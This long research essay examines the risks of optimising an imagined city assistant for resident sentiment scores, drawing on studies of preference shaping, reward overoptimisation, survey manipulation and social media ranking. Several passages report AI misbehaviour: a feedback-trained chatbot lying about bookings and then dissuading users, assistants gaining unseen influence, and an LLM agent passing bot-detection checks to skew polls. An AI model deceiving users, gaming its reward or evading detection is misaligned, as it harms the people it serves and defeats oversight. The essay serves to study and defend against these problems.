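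An AI system may influence real users without this showing in their ratings of it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI system that used information about people's circumstances gained influence over their decisions. They reported feeling more influenced, but the researchers detected no change in how they evaluated the AI in other respects. If the city's assistant gained influence this way, the council would not be able to tell from residents' satisfaction with it.

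### Influence compared with what?

A rule against influencing people would need a definition of influence. Carroll and colleagues compare how someone's preferences develop when the system acts with how they would have developed if it had done nothing. But it isn't obvious what doing nothing means for the city's assistant. Without the assistant, residents might have read a letter from the council, heard an angry neighbour's account of the bus cut, or not found out until they were at the stop. Each would have left them in a different mood, so the estimate of the assistant's influence depends on which one the council chooses for comparison.

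The residents' past choices don't provide a neutral baseline either. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that repeatedly choosing the same kind of content may reflect an old preference, the effect of what people have already seen, or both. Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that people partly construct their preferences as they act and answer questions. People prefer a medical treatment more often when doctors give its survival rate than when they give the equivalent death rate. Asking residents how they feel about losing a bus may therefore help shape that feeling.

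People often welcome influence. If Bob hated his first piano lesson and then came to love playing, his ratings could be the same as in the conspiracy example, −100 followed by 100 each time, and he might be grateful that somebody had persuaded him to start. Schools, therapists and public health campaigns all try to change what people want. Ratings alone can't show which changes are legitimate, so someone has to make a moral judgement.

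Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which makes that judgement differently:

| Whose judgement the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores their earlier objections to the change |
| The person at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
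| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people to do better than that |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | May rule out almost any action |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Still allows quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose which version |
| Every version the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable option |

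Satisfying the preferences a person starts with can also leave them worse off. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will keep encouraging him to write long after he has started to hate it.

### Limits on optimisation and on influence

The simplest remedy is to optimise less. The *CharacterFlywheel* developers stopped training directly on predicted thumbs-ups and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. They also capped the new model's win rate against the old one, as judged by the reward model, at 70%, because a higher rate would suggest that the new model was exploiting the reward model's errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives some theoretical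 support for choosing among a limited number of replies. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the best score grows only slowly as the number of replies increases. This avoids the runaway scores that Kwa and colleagues describe, although a modest score can still consist mostly of error.

Developers also need to know when further optimisation starts doing harm, so they can decide when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the true score fall because they had a second model to represent it. The city has no such model of its residents' welfare, and if it had one, it would presumably use that model to produce the score.

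Attempts to train out the harmful behaviour worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the chatbot's training, but much of the harmful behaviour remained even when these made up 75% of the data. The safety examples improved the chatbot's results on the standard tests, which could give its developers false confidence. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in several cases, but in the booking experiment the chatbot stopped lying about its bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

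Developers could also reward a recommender for showing what a separate model predicts the user would like, instead of for actual clicks. This reduces the recommender's incentive to change the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that such a model soon becomes outdated. If someone develops an interest in politics on their own, the recommender will keep withholding political articles unless the model updates, and if the model updates from the user's behaviour, the incentive to change that behaviour returns.

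*Constructive Alignment* proposes a budget for how far a system could shift someone's preferences from a baseline over a period, along with a limit on any single step. This could slow harmful changes while leaving room for ordinary influence, but designers would still have to choose the baseline, a way to measure distance between preferences, and the size of the budget. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on culture and stage of life. The budget would also limit good influence as well as bad. If it stopped the assistant from gradually lowering residents' expectations of their buses, it could also stop the assistant from convincing them, with sound evidence, that the clinic needs the money more.

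## How citizens, outsiders and operators can distort the score

The people who tried out Beer's meters rigged them just to fluster a lecturer. Once a city uses a sentiment score to decide which buses run, people have stronger reasons to interfere with it. Residents can misreport their feelings, and outsiders can pose as residents. The officials or companies in charge of the score may have the strongest motive, because it measures their performance.

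### Residents who exaggerate

In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, the economists Frey and Gallus (2013) accept that people's answers about happiness are fairly trustworthy as long as nothing depends on them, but not once a government announces that it will try to raise a national happiness index. Under a right-wing government, left-wing voters then have a reason to understate their happiness, and right-wing voters have a reason to overstate theirs. Nobody can observe how they really feel, so lying has no consequences for them except perhaps a bad conscience. Frey and Gallus don't predict which way the index would move, since that depends on how many people misreport in each direction and by how much.

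In the survey about the empty bus depot, honest ratings gave the music venue an average of 5.95 and the car park 4. The 45 neighbours had rated the venue at 1 and the car park at 4. Each neighbour who changes those ratings to 0 for the venue and 10 for the car park narrows the gap by 0.07 points, so 28 of them can put the car park ahead, by 5.68 to 5.67. If the 55 music lovers hear about this, they can lower their rating of the car park from 4 to 0. When everyone rates one option 10 and the other 0, the venue wins by 5.5 to 4.5, which is the 55–45 majority vote on a different scale. The best argument for averaging was that it takes account of how strongly people feel, but exaggerated ratings no longer contain that information.

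How many people would do this is uncertain. Frey and Gallus assume that most respondents would have few moral scruples about it, but *Incentives in Surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2019) cites research in which people strongly preferred telling the truth even when they could easily lie. A lone resident also has little to gain, because one answer among 1,000 can move an average on a 10-point scale by at most 0.01. Organised groups are a bigger worry. A campaign to save the number 14 could ask its members to open the city's chat every day and press the unhappiest face. The campaign would have much less influence over a random survey, because it couldn't choose who received the questions.

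### Operators who choose how to count

In *Political economy of happiness* (2013), Frey and Gallus worry more about the people who run the index. A government that wants a higher score can earn it, for instance by reducing unemployment, but changing how it measures happiness is quicker. They list the ways a government can change the measurement, and most have a close equivalent for a ministry or company that runs a sentiment score.

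| What a government could do to a happiness index | What the operator of a sentiment score could do |
|---|---|
| Hold the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day | Ask for a rating just after the assistant has solved a problem |
| Ask about life satisfaction before politics, since the reverse order can lower the answers | Show the smiley faces before the notice about the cancelled bus |
| Exclude prisoners, immigrants or the mentally ill, and include visitors | Count only active users, so that people who gave up in disgust disappear |
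| Send reminders to people who are probably content and ignore other non-respondents | Send reminders only to users whom the mood model rates as happy |
| Drop very low answers as not serious | Classify furious messages as spam or abuse |
| Switch to a more flattering index | Retrain the mood model several times and keep the version with the highest average |
| Delete unhappy answers and invent happy ones | Have a language model answer for residents who didn't reply, and adjust it until the results look good |

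An honest engineer might do several of the things in the right-hand column, because chat logs contain spam, mood models need retraining, and statisticians routinely estimate missing answers. This makes manipulation hard to prove. It also means that a team under pressure could inflate the score without anyone deciding to cheat, by checking its methods carefully only when the number falls.

Frey and Gallus also imagine a government handing out a pill that makes people feel happier. This is the same idea as Yudkowsky's euphoric drug, except that a government rather than a machine provides it.

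Frey and Gallus support their case with examples from economic statistics. In 2012, Argentina's official inflation rate was 9.7%, while *The Economist* put the real rate at about 24%. Some governments lower their unemployment rate by leaving out people who have been out of work for a long time. The European Commission found "deliberate misreporting" in Greece's deficit and debt figures. Frey and Gallus expect a happiness index to be more prone to manipulation, for two reasons. First, a government has more reason to falsify a number if voters judge it by that number alone than if they judge it by a dozen. Second, nobody can check whether a resident who reported a 6 was really a 6, whereas Argentines could compare the official inflation rate with prices in the shops.

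Frey and Gallus argue from incentives and give no example of a government falsifying a happiness index. They acknowledge that there is little research on how much governments manipulate even their economic data. Their argument also assumes that voters come to judge a government mainly on happiness, which doesn't describe countries that publish life satisfaction alongside many other statistics. It fits an AI system with a single target better, because everything the system does depends on that number. If the same company builds the system and computes the score, outsiders may have no data to check the score.

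### Outsiders who pose as residents

People faked survey answers for money long before language models could. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry in which people buy and sell worker accounts and share tips on getting into paid surveys. Some respondents who looked like bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English.

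In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether a language model could pass as a human survey respondent. Westwood built a program around OpenAI's o4-mini and gave it about 500 words of general instructions. For each survey, the program received an invented person's age, education, income, home state and other characteristics, and it remembered its earlier answers to stay consistent. It could also imitate human reading speeds, mouse movements and typing errors. Across 300 invented people and 20 questions designed to catch bots and careless respondents, it made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts. It usually declined tasks that would have revealed unusual ability, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

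Westwood then added an instruction to favour one political party. The invented people kept reporting the same mix of party loyalties, but the share who approved of the president went from 34% to 98% or to zero, depending on the party. Seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign had about 1,600 respondents each. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 invented respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in each poll. Each survey they completed cost about five cents, while a typical survey might pay a respondent $1.50.

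A few fake answers can mislead a system that responds to small changes in a mood score, much as a small push can reverse a very close race. If 1,599 real people have an average mood of 6.2, adding 52 fake ones who all answer 0 lowers the average to 6.0. If losing a job lowers a person's rating by about 0.4 points, the average would fall by the same amount if half the city lost their jobs.

Westwood didn't try to corrupt a real poll. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than going undetected for months on a well-run survey platform, which tracks each account's history and devices and looks for unusual patterns across surveys. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction is fair. Westwood also accepts that fake respondents would need accounts and would have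 to be selected for a poll.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimates of how often AI agents answer online surveys. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that best distinguished the two groups. One test checked for unnaturally fast or regular typing, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of the people tested, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, while every commercial agent with simple instructions did. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a CloudResearch service that recruits from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those failures may have come from real people who looked up answers or pasted text. A study funded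 by Prolific also found large differences between suppliers. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

One agent in Zhang and colleagues' study escaped detection completely. Its designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Nobody could make money that way, which Zhang and colleagues find reassuring, but the loss might not deter someone who wanted to change the result. Running 52 such undetectable respondents would cost about $324, plus the cost of getting them onto the platform.

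### Coordinated personas on social media

A score based on public posts is even more exposed, because anyone can open an account and post. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* about groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, pursue a shared goal in different words, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. A swarm could be harder to detect than older bot networks, which often repeated the same text at the same time, because it could give each account its own slang, schedule and opinions on other subjects.

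Suppose a developer who owns flats along the old number 14 route runs 2,000 such accounts. Their complaints would lower the city's mood score directly. They could also make real residents think everyone else was furious, and some might become angrier as a result. Even an honest survey would then record that anger, because real people would be reporting it. If the council published the score every week, the developer could also see which kinds of complaint had moved it.

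Schroeder and colleagues present much of this as a projection in their *Science* article, which is a policy paper. Their main historical example is a reason not to overstate the danger. During Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back human operators. This is plausible, but cheaper messages don't necessarily persuade more people. A score that counts posts is still easier to move than public opinion, because the accounts only have to post and don't have to persuade anyone.

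Swarms might also influence the models that interpret sentiment by adding text to their training data. Schroeder and colleagues point to a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI developers will train on the text.

### Defences and their costs

Frey and Gallus suggest having a body independent of the government construct the index, much as independent central banks set monetary policy in some countries. Frey (2012) is less hopeful in *Happiness And Public Policies*, a report for an expert group appointed by the king of Bhutan. Even formally independent central banks tended to follow governments' wishes during the financial crisis, and Frey calls it an illusion that any public institution could be completely isolated from politics. Academics can expose manipulation, but they may lose research money or official posts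 if they do.

Frey would rather have trade unions, environmental groups and others publish competing indices. Rigging one index would then achieve less, and a suspicious gap between indices would be easier to notice. This works well for people who read several indices and make up their own minds. But an AI system that needs one target can't use the indices until somebody combines them, and whoever does that gains much of the power that competition was supposed to remove.

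Publishing the method in advance would stop many of the tricks in the table. If the city announces its questions, survey dates and rules for excluding answers before it collects any data, it can't choose the most flattering version afterwards. But publishing everything helps outsiders cheat. In Zhang and colleagues' study, all six agents built without knowledge of the tests were caught, but the one whose designer knew them never was. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep changing their tests. However, an operator could use a secret fraud filter to discard unhappy people's answers, so the city would need an independent auditor who could see the filter and the answers it rejected.

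Filters can remove real people even when operators have no bad intent. Westwood warns that harder tests may exclude respondents who have less education or aren't native speakers. Detectors for coordinated accounts have a similar weakness, because genuine protests also come in bursts. When the council cancels the number 14, hundreds of residents may write much the same complaint within an hour.

Random sampling avoids part of this problem, because the researchers choose the respondents and fake ones can't volunteer. *Public opinion trends in American society* describes AI respondents as a much smaller threat to such samples and virtually no threat to face-to-face interviews. But many of the people selected refuse to take part, and interviews are slow and expensive. If a council can afford a good survey only twice a year, it can't use the results to adjust an assistant's notices every week.

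Checking identities would let the city keep collecting answers online, but a real person can pass the check and then let a program answer. Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of people online have no identification, that criminals can take over verified accounts, and that dissidents may need anonymity to speak safely. They suggest letting people prove that they are real without revealing who they are. Residents would have to trust that system before telling the council how unhappy the council had made them.

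### Paying people to tell the truth

In 2004, the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. His method, the Bayesian truth serum, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It pays a bonus for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The version that Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) use in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* gives someone who chooses answer *k* this score:

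$$\text{score} = \log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here *x̄ⱼ* is the share of people who give answer *j*, *yⱼ* is this person's prediction of that share, and *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer *k*. The first term is positive when her answer is surprisingly common. The second is zero if her predictions are perfect and negative otherwise.

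The method relies on people treating their own feelings as evidence about others. Suppose residents who are satisfied with the buses expect 50% of the city to agree with them, while dissatisfied residents expect only 20% to be satisfied. If each resident's expectation is right and everyone else answers honestly, the first term of the score would be:

| Resident's true feeling | If she answers "satisfied" | If she answers "dissatisfied" |
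|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.46 | −0.24 |
| Dissatisfied | −0.18 | 0.09 |

Both residents expect to score higher by telling the truth. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium in a large population, meaning nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that people start from the same beliefs about the population, update them rationally, and care only about the score.

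Baillon and colleagues tried the method on 864 Americans, who said whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment or worry a lot on the previous day. In an ordinary questionnaire, it made no difference. Some participants instead got a questionnaire with the less common answers already filled in, such as "no" for enjoyment, and many left them unchanged. The method's payments reduced this bias for the questions about emotions, apparently because people made more effort, but not for more complicated questions about health. Baillon and colleagues conclude that a careful survey doesn't need the payments, but their participants had no political reason to lie. An earlier experiment by Weaver and Prelec is closer to the city's problem. They paid people for each item they claimed to recognise, which encouraged false claims, and the truth serum reduced them.

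The method can be very effective when the score is the only incentive. Mytsyk and colleagues used it to train a language model on true-or-false questions without giving it the correct answers. The share of answers the model changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%. A resident, however, also has a stake in the decision. Baillon and colleagues paid participants $2.58 on average, and the truth serum could raise or lower that by at most $1.29. Someone who will have to buy a car unless the number 14 comes back would gladly give up that much to report a 0, and the developer with 2,000 fake accounts could ignore the payment.

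## Evidence from social media feeds

Social media companies already do at full scale what the imaginary city plans to do. They rank posts mainly by predicted clicks, replies and shares, so most of the evidence is about engagement. But some platforms have also tried to rank for well-being or satisfaction, and outside researchers have rebuilt feeds to see what changes.

### What engagement ranking promotes

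To find out what a ranking algorithm adds, researchers need to know what people would have seen without it. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, in random order.

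The tweets that the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the comparison tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. In a bell curve, a shift of that size moves the average above about 68% of the original values. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75. The algorithm's picks also contained more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). People's choice of whom to follow can't fully explain these differences, because the comparison tweets all came from accounts they followed.

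Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They preferred the chronological set of political tweets by 0.18 standard deviations, but across all tweets they slightly preferred the algorithm's set, by 0.06 standard deviations. A company that tracked only average satisfaction would have concluded that its algorithm was a small improvement.

The results for mood were even less clear. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms keep the versions of an algorithm that bring people back. But readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey: anger (0.27), happiness (0.12), anxiety (0.12) and sadness (0.09). The same tweets would have improved a sentiment score based on happiness and worsened one based on anger. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general,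 and they had to consider each tweet in turn, which few people do when scrolling.

People may engage with posts they don't want to see because they are arguing with them. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their personal values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm amplified. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values.

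X has weighted predicted replies much more heavily than predicted likes, so a user who replies to a post to condemn it may see more like it, and reply to those too. Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a possible explanation for the mismatch between the algorithm's choices and users' values, but one that still needs a causal test. They had usable engagement data from only 149 participants over 24 hours, and few of the recorded actions were replies. In a second study, the algorithm's choices matched Republicans' values very slightly and conflicted with Democrats', so the mismatch may depend a good deal on which side dominates the platform.

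William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders supply the ranking, so they didn't have to guess at a company's code. They published the experiment in *Nature* in 2026, and Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes it. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans used an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

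In a two-month study on Bluesky, people on the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. But their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, which covers four simulated-feed studies with 7,295 participants, reports a more worrying result. Engagement ranking made moral and emotional political posts seem more normal than they were, and this was associated with a stronger intention to write such posts. The Bluesky study is better evidence because it measured behavior on a real network rather than intentions on an artificial one. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and habits might take longer than two months to change.

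### Whether feeds change their readers

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest experiments on this question on both platforms during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both. After three months, their polarisation and political knowledge had not changed significantly.

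In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether hearing mostly from their own side makes people more extreme. In an experiment with 23,377 users, they reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, and the experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

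Meta employees worked on these studies, but under the agreement the company could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a response to Guess and colleagues in *Science*, criticizes the comparison with the algorithmic feed because Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the control group, so the experiment partly compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

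Switching an algorithm off may also fail to show what effects it had while it was on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their opinions on policy and current events moved in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they became more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it.

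The researchers found that the algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists and that some users began to follow them. Those accounts stayed in the users' feeds after the algorithm was switched off, which likely explains the difference. If the city's assistant changed residents in a similarly lasting way, the council could switch it off for a month, see no change, and wrongly conclude that it had never influenced them.

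Neither switch affected life satisfaction or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other). A council that tracked only residents' satisfaction would have missed the change in their political opinions.

Together, these experiments are fairly strong evidence that changing one person's feed for a few weeks or months rarely has a large effect on how much that person dislikes the other party. They provide much less evidence about changing everyone's feed at once, because only a tiny part of publishers' and politicians' audiences was in each experiment, so publishers and politicians kept writing for the platform's usual algorithm.

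### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed everybody's feed in 2018 and gave well-being as the reason. That January, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading news was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

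Most public knowledge of what happened next comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive found in these documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 for reasons staff never fully worked out, and they feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

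The company had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction was worth. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected partly what people valued and partly what kept them posting. Metz reports these values for the first half of 2018:

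| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that some replies to invitations earned 5 points and others 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

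Suppose a resident of the imaginary city posts a photo of her new baby and 40 friends press "like". If likes from friends count in full, the photo earns 40 points. Another resident writes a post blaming cyclists for the loss of the number 14 bus, and five strangers write angry comments, which earn the post 5 × 30 × 0.3 = 45 points. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text, so insults and congratulations could both qualify.

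The formula had a similar problem with emojis. A reaction was worth five times as much as a like because it showed that the post had made a greater emotional impression, as Nieman Lab (2021) explains. The formula ignored whether the emotion was good or bad, so an angry face earned as much as a heart. It also gave 30 points to a reshare with enough text, even though many people in Facebook's own survey had put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as a conversation between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

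The change was a success by the company's usual measures. It slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 research note reporting that time spent on the News Feed rose. People also found content from close friends and family more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

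That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. BuzzFeed had an obvious interest in the matter because it depended on Facebook for traffic, but a Facebook researcher who checked in November found that links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative.

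Political parties told Facebook that they had also adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. According to the documents, some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions toward ones that did better on the platform.

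These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians who run negative campaigns may want to blame an algorithm. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the platform existed. No one ran a controlled experiment comparing Polish users on the old and new feeds. Still, the parties' explanation fits the formula, and Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from their own data, writing in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

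Two kinds of error seem to have combined. From the first day, the formula gave points for hostile comments as if they were meaningful. Publishers and parties then noticed what scored well and produced more of it. A better formula could have avoided much of the measurement error, but people would probably have gamed any formula they could learn to exploit, although what they produced would have depended on what it rewarded.

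Facebook spent the following years correcting how it ranked posts. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, catalogues internal documents that include a plan to stop counting bullying and excessive comments as meaningful interactions. In 2020 the company lowered the weight of the angry reaction to 1.5 points and then to zero. The team had also considered 0.5, and discussed with the communications department which figure would be easier to defend in public. Emojis also meant different things in different places. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

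Another correction concerned "downstream" interactions, Facebook's term for comments and shares further along a chain of reshares. The algorithm boosted posts that it predicted would get them. In early tests, reducing this boost for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI stands for meaningful social interactions).

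Zuckerberg's condition meant that corrections to the metric were judged by the metric itself. If a formula wrongly counts angry arguments as meaningful, any change that reduces them will appear to make Facebook less meaningful. The team needed an independent measure of whether users were better off, such as one based on the well-being Zuckerberg had invoked in 2018, and that measure had to take priority when it conflicted with the metric.

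### Asking people what they want to see

A more direct method is to ask users about what they have just seen. In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, engineering executive Cristos Goodrow explained why the company had stopped relying first on clicks and then on watch time. A viewer can watch random videos until late at night and regret it, so YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and treats the time they spent on it as valuable only if they give it four or five. Few people respond, so the company trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings.

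YouTube's system carries out the loop's middle steps, from surveying viewers to ranking videos. However, it measures satisfaction with a video, and Goodrow offered no evidence that people who watch more four-star videos have better lives. YouTube also continues to use clicks and watch time alongside the predicted ratings.

Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that doing so can improve user retention. This is encouraging, because it means that companies can profit from asking people what they want. It also suggests that companies are more likely to keep survey questions whose answers help retain users than questions whose answers imply that some users should spend less time on the platform, which are much harder to justify.

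Milli and colleagues used their participants' answers to simulate a feed ranked by stated preference. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 that person had assessed. This feed was less partisan and less hostile than the one Twitter's algorithm produced. It also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and readers felt happier.

The feed became less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It became less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers felt no better about their opponents than they did with Twitter's algorithm. A sentiment score would record each reader's more pleasant feed as an improvement, even though people on both sides still read abuse of the other.

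The result comes from a very small pool of tweets, about half of which an engagement algorithm had selected. People might choose civil posts by their opponents if the pool contained more of them. Milli and colleagues also tested a small change: when a reader wanted two tweets equally, they put the less hostile one first. This greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more content from their own side. It worked because the researchers added their own judgement about what makes public conversation better, which was not part of the readers' stated preferences.

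### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder X's feed as people read it. A language model scored political posts on eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged any post with at least four. The experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, involved 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. After three days with their normal feed, some participants spent a week with flagged posts moved far down the feed, and others spent a week with extra flagged posts added.

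People who saw fewer of these posts ended the week feeling 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Neither treatment had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

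The experiment also measured mood. In a short survey shown in the feed, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness about 4 points lower. When the researchers asked about emotions after the experiment, the differences were no longer significant. The in-feed survey is better evidence that a feed can affect feelings than the 2012 Facebook experiment on emotional contagion, which measured only the words in people's posts. But the effect was probably short-lived. A system that surveyed people while they scrolled would have detected that it was reducing their anger and sadness, but it might have found no effect if it had surveyed them a day later.

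*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of feeds for much longer. The team invited researchers to submit algorithms, chose three, added two of its own, and tested all five on 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. The lead researcher, Jonathan Stray, had argued in 2020 that platforms should optimise for well-being.

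- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if classifiers detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved insults and moral outrage down.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took an unexpected position.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model thought both Democrats and Republicans would value.
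- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings.

On average, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because people felt cooler toward their own side. People also trusted others in general slightly more. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

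Participants spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers don't know why X was different. The increase on X shows that a platform's existing algorithm isn't necessarily the best even at holding attention, so a less divisive feed need not always cost the company money.

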